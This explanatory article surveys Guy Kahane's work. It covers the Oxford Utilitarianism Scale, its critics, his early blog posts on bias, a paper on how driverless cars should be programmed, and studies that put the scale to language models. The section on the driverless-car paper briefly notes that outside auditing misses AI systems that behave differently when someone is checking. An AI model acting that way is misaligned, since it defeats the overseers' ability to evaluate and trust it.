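Earlier researchers had found it puzzling that people with psychopathic traits tend to make more "utilitarian" judgements, since utilitarians are supposed to care about everybody. In these results, those traits are associated only with accepting instrumental harm. Empathy seems to make people more likely to think we should give a kidney to a stranger, but less likely to approve of harming an innocent person to help several. Kahane and his colleagues suggest that this makes utilitarianism psychologically unstable, because the empathy that attracts people to one half of it puts them off the other.

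The result for religion also has a plausible explanation. Pope John Paul II condemned utilitarianism for treating persons as things, which is an objection to instrumental harm. Impartial beneficence is much closer to loving one's neighbour. But the correlation between religiosity and impartial beneficence is small, and religious people were far less willing to give up traditional moral rules (−.48).

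### Why moral philosophers are different

The researchers also gave the scale to 81 people who worked in moral philosophy, just over half of them graduate students. In this group, the correlation between the two parts was .75.

One explanation is that philosophers try to make their views consistent. Someone who begins with great concern for distant strangers may eventually be persuaded by argument that we should sometimes harm one person to help several. Someone else may start by rejecting rules against harm, look for a principle to replace them, and settle on promoting everyone's good. In both cases, the person already holds one half of the theory and reasons their way to the other.

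Moral philosophy may also attract people who already have both attitudes. The correlation was about as high among graduate students as among more senior philosophers, so if training is responsible, its effect must come early.

How the researchers recruited philosophers probably raised the figure too. To get a range of opinion, they wrote to groups that lean towards utilitarianism, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and to groups that lean against it, such as a conservative Catholic centre for bioethics. A sample with many people from both ends will show a stronger correlation than one with more people in the middle. Even so, the gap between .14 and .75 is probably too big for recruitment alone to explain.

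### Replies and rival measures

Paul Conway, Greene and two colleagues answered the 2015 paper in 2018 with seven studies. They call a judgement utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or general philosophy. They found that philosophers who consider themselves utilitarians or consequentialists are especially likely to approve of sacrificing one person to save several.

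Conway and his colleagues based their main argument on process dissociation, a technique that compares ordinary dilemmas with versions where the harm would not bring about a greater good. People who refuse in both versions seem to be averse to harm as such, while those who accept the harm only when it does more good are paying attention to outcomes. With the usual analysis, they got many of the same results as Kahane. But once they separated the two tendencies, antisocial traits were associated with a weaker aversion to harm, not with more attention to outcomes. They also found evidence that people who approve of sacrifices are partly motivated by a moral concern to minimise harm.

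Kahane and colleagues had already addressed this technique in the paper on the scale. They argued that preferring to save five people rather than one in an emergency doesn't make someone impartial, because it doesn't require them to give anything up or to choose between strangers and family. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a moral motive. Their own results also gave Conway some support, because people who scored higher on impartial beneficence found the sacrifices somewhat less wrong. In 2015 they had found no such link between judgements about sacrifices and responses to their "greater good" dilemmas, and they weren't sure why the results differed.

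In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) describe a further problem with the usual dilemmas. The utilitarian answer is to act and the deontological answer is to do nothing, so a person who simply dislikes intervening will look like a deontologist. Their alternative, the CNI model, separately estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

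To do this, it uses four versions of each dilemma. In one, a hospital director can stop a deadly virus by giving an infected student a drug that will kill her. In another, the virus causes only stomach cramps, so killing her would do more harm than good. In the remaining two, the norm is to act by saving the student, who will die unless the director lets her out of quarantine to be treated at home. Letting her out could spread the deadly virus in one version and the mild one in the other.

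In the model, a person's answer follows the consequences with probability C. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N, and if it follows neither, the person prefers inaction with probability I. The chance of approving the action in a case like the footbridge is therefore

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

For someone with C = 0.3, N = 0.6 and I = 0.5, the chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 44%. If N falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 58%. The person then seems more utilitarian without caring more about consequences.

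The same doubt applies to the Oxford scale. People who score high on both parts are more likely to favour sacrifices, but work by Anita Körner and others suggests that this comes more from a weaker regard for norms than from a stronger focus on consequences (cited in Carron, Blanc and colleagues, *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, 2023).

Carron and her colleagues tested a French version of the scale on 552 people. They found the same two parts, with average scores of 4.10 for impartial beneficence and 3.19 for instrumental harm. There is also a validated Turkish version and a Polish one that has not yet been fully validated. Researchers have also put the statements to language models. Several studies have found a positive correlation between the two parts, while others have found none. The parts seem to be distinct, but they may not be as unrelated as the first samples suggested.

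These replies don't refute Kahane's central point that approving of a sacrifice in a trolley case doesn't make someone a utilitarian in general. Conway and Greene's definition doesn't require it to. The suggestion that such judgements mainly express antisocial tendencies is less well supported, because many people who make them do seem to care about reducing harm.

### Harming animals and people

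Kahane still thinks sacrificial dilemmas are useful for studying instrumental harm. He returned to them in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, a 2021 paper led by Caviola whose other authors include Everett, Faber and Savulescu. The title comes from a phrase by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In ten studies with a total of 4,662 participants, the researchers asked whether people object as much to harming a few animals to save more animals as to harming a few people to save more people.

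Participants found it more acceptable to sacrifice animals than humans, partly because they thought animals suffer less and have simpler minds. But the difference remained even when Caviola and his colleagues described the animals as more intelligent and more capable of suffering than some of the humans. They attribute this remaining difference to speciesism, giving a being less moral weight merely because of its species.

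Participants objected most to sacrificing humans, then dogs, then chimpanzees, then pigs, and least to sacrificing inanimate objects. Their answers were more graded than the sharp line between animals and people that Nozick's phrase suggests. People seem to hold less firmly to the rule against using one to save several when they value the one less.

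## What links him to debates about rationality and AI?

Early in his career Kahane worked alongside people who later became prominent in debates about AI, but he has written very little about it himself. His main contribution is a paper on driverless cars. Computer scientists have also asked language models to respond to the statements in the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, but those studies are not evidence of what he thinks about AI.

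### The Future of Humanity Institute and *Overcoming Bias*

Kahane was a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2006 to 2012, according to his CV (Kahane, 2017). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Institute in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, and it did some of the first academic work on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. The university closed it in 2024. Kahane co-wrote a chapter on well-being and enhancement with Anders Sandberg, one of the Institute's researchers, and an article with him on when reducing a capacity can count as enhancing someone. The CV, which runs to September 2017, lists no publication or talk with AI in its title.

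Bostrom also wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about systematic mistakes in human thinking that started on 20 November 2006. Its main writers were Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already working on how to make advanced AI safe. The *Overcoming Bias* wiki page on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of the blog, lists two posts by Kahane from the blog's first weeks. The list stops at 14 December, so he may have written more later.

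In *Pascalian Meditations* (28 November), Kahane replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called Hanson's kind of truth-seeking quixotic. He finds two objections in Cowen's remarks. One, which he associates with Augustine and Pascal, is that trying to correct our biases is bound to fail because we would have to do it with the same biased minds. Kahane answers that this objection oddly assumes that we know enough about our biases to predict that they will spoil any correction, but not enough to do anything about them. He sees no good reason to believe that.

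The other objection is that trying too hard to avoid bias might leave us with fewer true beliefs. Philosophers have a similar worry about consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. People who try to work out which act is right in this sense will often get it wrong, and may do less good than if they had followed ordinary moral rules. But Kahane points out that they get it wrong largely because they are biased, and it is hard to see how the aim of overcoming bias could itself be a bias.

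This answer is too quick. Six days later, Hanson suggested on the same blog that the biases we notice may cancel out others that we don't. If so, correcting the ones we notice could make us less accurate, even if our desire to correct them isn't biased.

Kahane also guessed that people who are keen on reducing bias tend to sympathise with consequentialism, and asked readers whether he was right. His later experiments were on a similar question, namely which attitudes go together with utilitarian ones.

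### The placebo puzzle

In *Bias, Well-Being, and the Placebo Effect* (2 December), Kahane asks why we should get rid of a bias that makes us happier. He starts from a 1988 review by the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown, who concluded that self-deceptive illusions are normal and seem to be good for us. In his example, believing that a remedy will ease your pain will probably ease it, even if the remedy is worthless. A careful sceptic can't easily believe in a worthless remedy, so she suffers more than a gullible person would, which seems unfair.

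Kahane considers four ways out:

1. We can now deal with pain well enough without placebos.
2. Gullible people also suffer from the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm makes you feel worse, so their gains and losses balance out.
3. Sceptics deceive themselves too, but in more sophisticated ways.
4. Gullibility is a general fault. You can't be gullible only when it helps you, and on the whole it does you much more harm than good.

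He chooses the last, mostly because the others are weaker. He thinks it is only partly true that we can do without placebos or that sceptics can fool themselves, and he says there is no evidence that nocebo effects offset the benefits of placebos. But he ends by asking whether we could correct our biases selectively. If we could, his own answer would fail, because people could keep the useful illusions and drop the rest.

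One commenter questioned whether placebos require a false belief. Patients in blind trials know they may be taking a dummy pill, and it often helps them anyway. If uncertainty is enough, sceptics lose less than Kahane supposed. Others doubted that placebos do much. Kahane replied that he was writing only about pain, where brain imaging supported the effect. In 2008 he co-wrote an imaging study on how religious belief can relieve pain.

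Yudkowsky agreed that we can't pick and choose. He wrote that once you have learned to see a bias, you just see it. But he disliked the question because he regarded truth as a sacred value. He compared comforting falsehoods to cocaine and argued that a happy but deluded life is fragile, since a single bad decision, such as not going to the doctor, can destroy it.

Hanson had written that he felt horrified to discover that his mind lied to him. He compared himself to someone who hates bugs and would rather hunt them down than pretend that his house has none. Unlike Yudkowsky, he hesitated to recommend this to everyone. He suggested that evolution has probably given most people roughly the right amount of bias, at least for the world our ancestors lived in. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection favours having lots of children, whether or not they make you happy.

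Kahane asked Hanson whether his horror was just a strong preference or a claim that self-deception is wrong in itself. Hanson wasn't sure how to tell the difference. Kahane thought that giving up our biases must benefit us in some way if we are to do it. Morality can require us to sacrifice our own good, but he found it implausible that truth can. He thought having true beliefs makes our lives better, though not necessarily happier.

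### Driverless cars

Kahane doesn't seem to have written or spoken publicly about AI risk, superintelligence or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values). His one substantial piece of writing on machines is *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021). It is about how much say the public should have in deciding whom a driverless car should save when it can't save everyone.

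They use the Moral Machine, an online survey in which Edmond Awad and his colleagues collected over 40 million answers from around the world. Participants preferred to save people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to favour people who obeyed the law, had high status, were a healthy weight or were female.

One option is to program cars to follow the strongest of these preferences. But the survey didn't ask about race or religion, and if it had, many people would probably have favoured their own group. A rule based on that preference would be wrong however popular it was. Another option is to ignore the public and rely on moral theory. But philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and their theories also depend partly on intuitions, so this would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". In a democracy,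 public support also gives a policy some legitimacy.

Owners should not program their own cars either. In an earlier survey, 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. But when participants rated how willing they were to buy various cars, on a scale from 1 to 100, they gave 50 to a car that protected them and their family and 19 to one that might sacrifice them.

Savulescu and his co-authors adapt reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. Rawls's method is mainly for one person thinking about their own views. The collective version starts from the public's judgements and has three steps:

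1. Screen the data. Policymakers check that the answers represent the whole population, don't depend on how someone worded the question, and match what people do. For example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive one do so.
2. Compare the preferences that remain with the main ethical theories. A preference gains support from each theory it fits.
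3. Deliberate, ideally with citizens' juries first and then among policymakers and experts, and recommend a policy.

Unlike Rawls's method, this one doesn't try to settle which theory is true. The Moral Machine data pass the screening reasonably well. The participants chose to take part and were disproportionately young men, but women and older people had much the same preferences. The paper then compares four preferences with three theories. The preference about disability comes from separate research. Contractualism here means choosing rules as if you didn't know which of the people involved you would be.

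| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | No | Yes | Yes | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Young over old | No | Yes | Probably, if the gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Women over men | No | No | No | Reject |
| Non-disabled over disabled | No | Depends on well-being | Perhaps, if severe | Inconclusive |

The Kantian column uses a strict reading in which everyone should get an equal chance, even if that means tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or five. Hardly anyone accepts this. In another study, 107 of 109 participants chose to save the five.

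The method works best on questions with obvious answers, such as whether cars should favour one sex. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready procedure for a popular preference that some theories support and others reject. Much also depends on which theories are compared, since two that favour saving more people can outweigh one that doesn't. Whoever screens the data must already make a moral judgement about which preferences are mere prejudice.

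This matters in the case of disability. If Barnes is right that disability is a mere difference, the preference for saving non-disabled people is a prejudice, and policymakers should perhaps discard it at the start. The paper leaves this open. It even cites evidence that people are bad at predicting what life with a disability is like, which Barnes had used against Kahane and Savulescu five years earlier.

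The paper comes closest to a general view about AI in a short passage near the end. Because many AI decisions will come out of computations too complex for even experts to follow, the paper recommends collecting the decisions that cars make and checking whether they make sense in light of our best ethical theories. If they don't, the algorithm is morally faulty. This is a sensible way to audit a system from the outside, but it doesn't address systems that behave differently when someone is checking.

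Savulescu has since taken the method further. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare it with referendums, which they think often miss the reasons behind people's votes. Savulescu also helps lead a national research programme in Singapore named after the method. AI is one of the programme's four main areas, according to a job notice posted by Bauer (2026).

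### The Oxford scale and language models

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues gave the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 15 language models from 2023 and 2024. A model's answer can change with the order of the options, so they wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the options reversed, and averaged the results. They ran each version ten times, for a total of 540 answers per model.

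They concluded that most models strongly reject instrumental harm and strongly endorse impartial beneficence, a combination that matches neither ordinary people's views nor any major moral theory. These are some of the average scores on the usual scale from 1 to 7, with human figures from the 282 people in Kahane's second sample.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
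| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

The claim about impartial beneficence doesn't hold for the strongest models. GPT-4 scored almost exactly the same as ordinary people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored significantly lower. The high scores came mostly from small models. Marraffini and colleagues do note that larger models were closer to people. The result for instrumental harm is firmer. Of the 11 models that gave consistent answers on it, nine scored significantly below ordinary people and one significantly above.

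They also had GPT-4 write new statements in the same style, and kept 90 after three experts reviewed them. Nine models gave similar answers to the new statements, but these did not include GPT-4, Gemini or Claude. No human sample answered the new statements. All of these models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested how discussion changes models' moral judgments. Six models rated moral dilemmas alone, and then two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds. Keshmirian had already found that human groups are more willing than individuals to sacrifice one person for several. The models' ratings shifted the same way in dilemmas that involve harming someone directly. In one dilemma, an enemy doctor will experiment on both of your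 children unless you hand over one. Two copies of a model first rated the acceptability of handing over a child at 2 and 3 out of 7, and ended at 6.

Keshmirian and colleagues used the Oxford scale to find out why. Discussion significantly raised the score for instrumental harm in five of the six models. They also report that impartial beneficence rose overall, but in their figures for each model, it fell significantly in three and didn't rise significantly in any. Unless there is a sign error, the groups became more willing to harm people without becoming more impartial, which a single score combining the two measures would not have shown.

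In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the scale to give a model a moral outlook rather than to measure one. They gave each of 12 models, including GPT-5.2, a set of questionnaire answers presented as its own, which either accepted or rejected a moral view throughout. Each model then responded to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

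For utilitarianism, they relied mainly on dilemmas from real history and used six of the nine Oxford statements as a check. Models that had "accepted" the Oxford statements scored on average 1.05 points further to the economic right and 4.01 points more authoritarian than those that had "rejected" them. With the historical dilemmas, the differences were 2.35 and 1.95 points.

This is weaker evidence about utilitarianism than it might seem. One of the six statements supports temporary political oppression, and another allows the torture of an innocent person to stop a bomb. A model that has just "agreed" with both will naturally sound more authoritarian. Three of the six statements are about impartial beneficence and three are about instrumental harm, so the test also combines two attitudes that rarely go together in ordinary people. Giving models each set of three separately would show which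 set is responsible.

### Does the scale measure the same thing in a model?

Kahane and his colleagues validated the scale using differences between people, and that evidence doesn't automatically apply to AI models. Running one model 540 times isn't equivalent to surveying 540 people, and 15 models are too few to repeat the factor analysis.

Agreeing with some of the statements also means something different for a model. A person who agrees that we should give a kidney to a stranger accepts a demand on their own body. Because a model has no kidneys, agreeing commits it to no sacrifice, and the willingness to sacrifice oneself is an important part of impartial beneficence.

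Low scores for instrumental harm might simply be due to safety training, since companies train models not to approve of violence. That would explain why this result is so consistent. The scores would still mean something, because any values a model has come from training. But a model could learn to avoid endorsing the word "torture" without having a general objection to using people as means, and its responses to nine statements can't show which is the case.

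Wording is also a problem, since the phrasing of the instructions significantly changed the answers in the benchmark. *MAEBE* (2025), a framework for testing groups of models on the 90 newer statements, also tests them with both the statement and the answer options reversed. A model with a stable view should get the same score both times. Yuan and colleagues warn against treating any such answers as beliefs, since they reflect the training text and the prompt.

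Still, 25 of the 30 scores in the benchmark were consistent across repeated runs. The scale does seem to record something stable in many models' answers, which is useful if people go to those models for moral advice.

Researchers also test AI models with sacrificial dilemmas, which Kahane argued in two 2015 papers are a poor measure of utilitarianism. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), which re-examines an earlier study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, cites both papers.

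A harder test is whether a model's score predicts its answers to other moral questions. In the study of group discussion, the results were mixed. Gemma 3 had the largest rise both in its ratings of the dilemmas and in its score for instrumental harm, as expected if the score is predictive. Qwen3 had the second-largest rise on the dilemmas, but its score for instrumental harm didn't go up.
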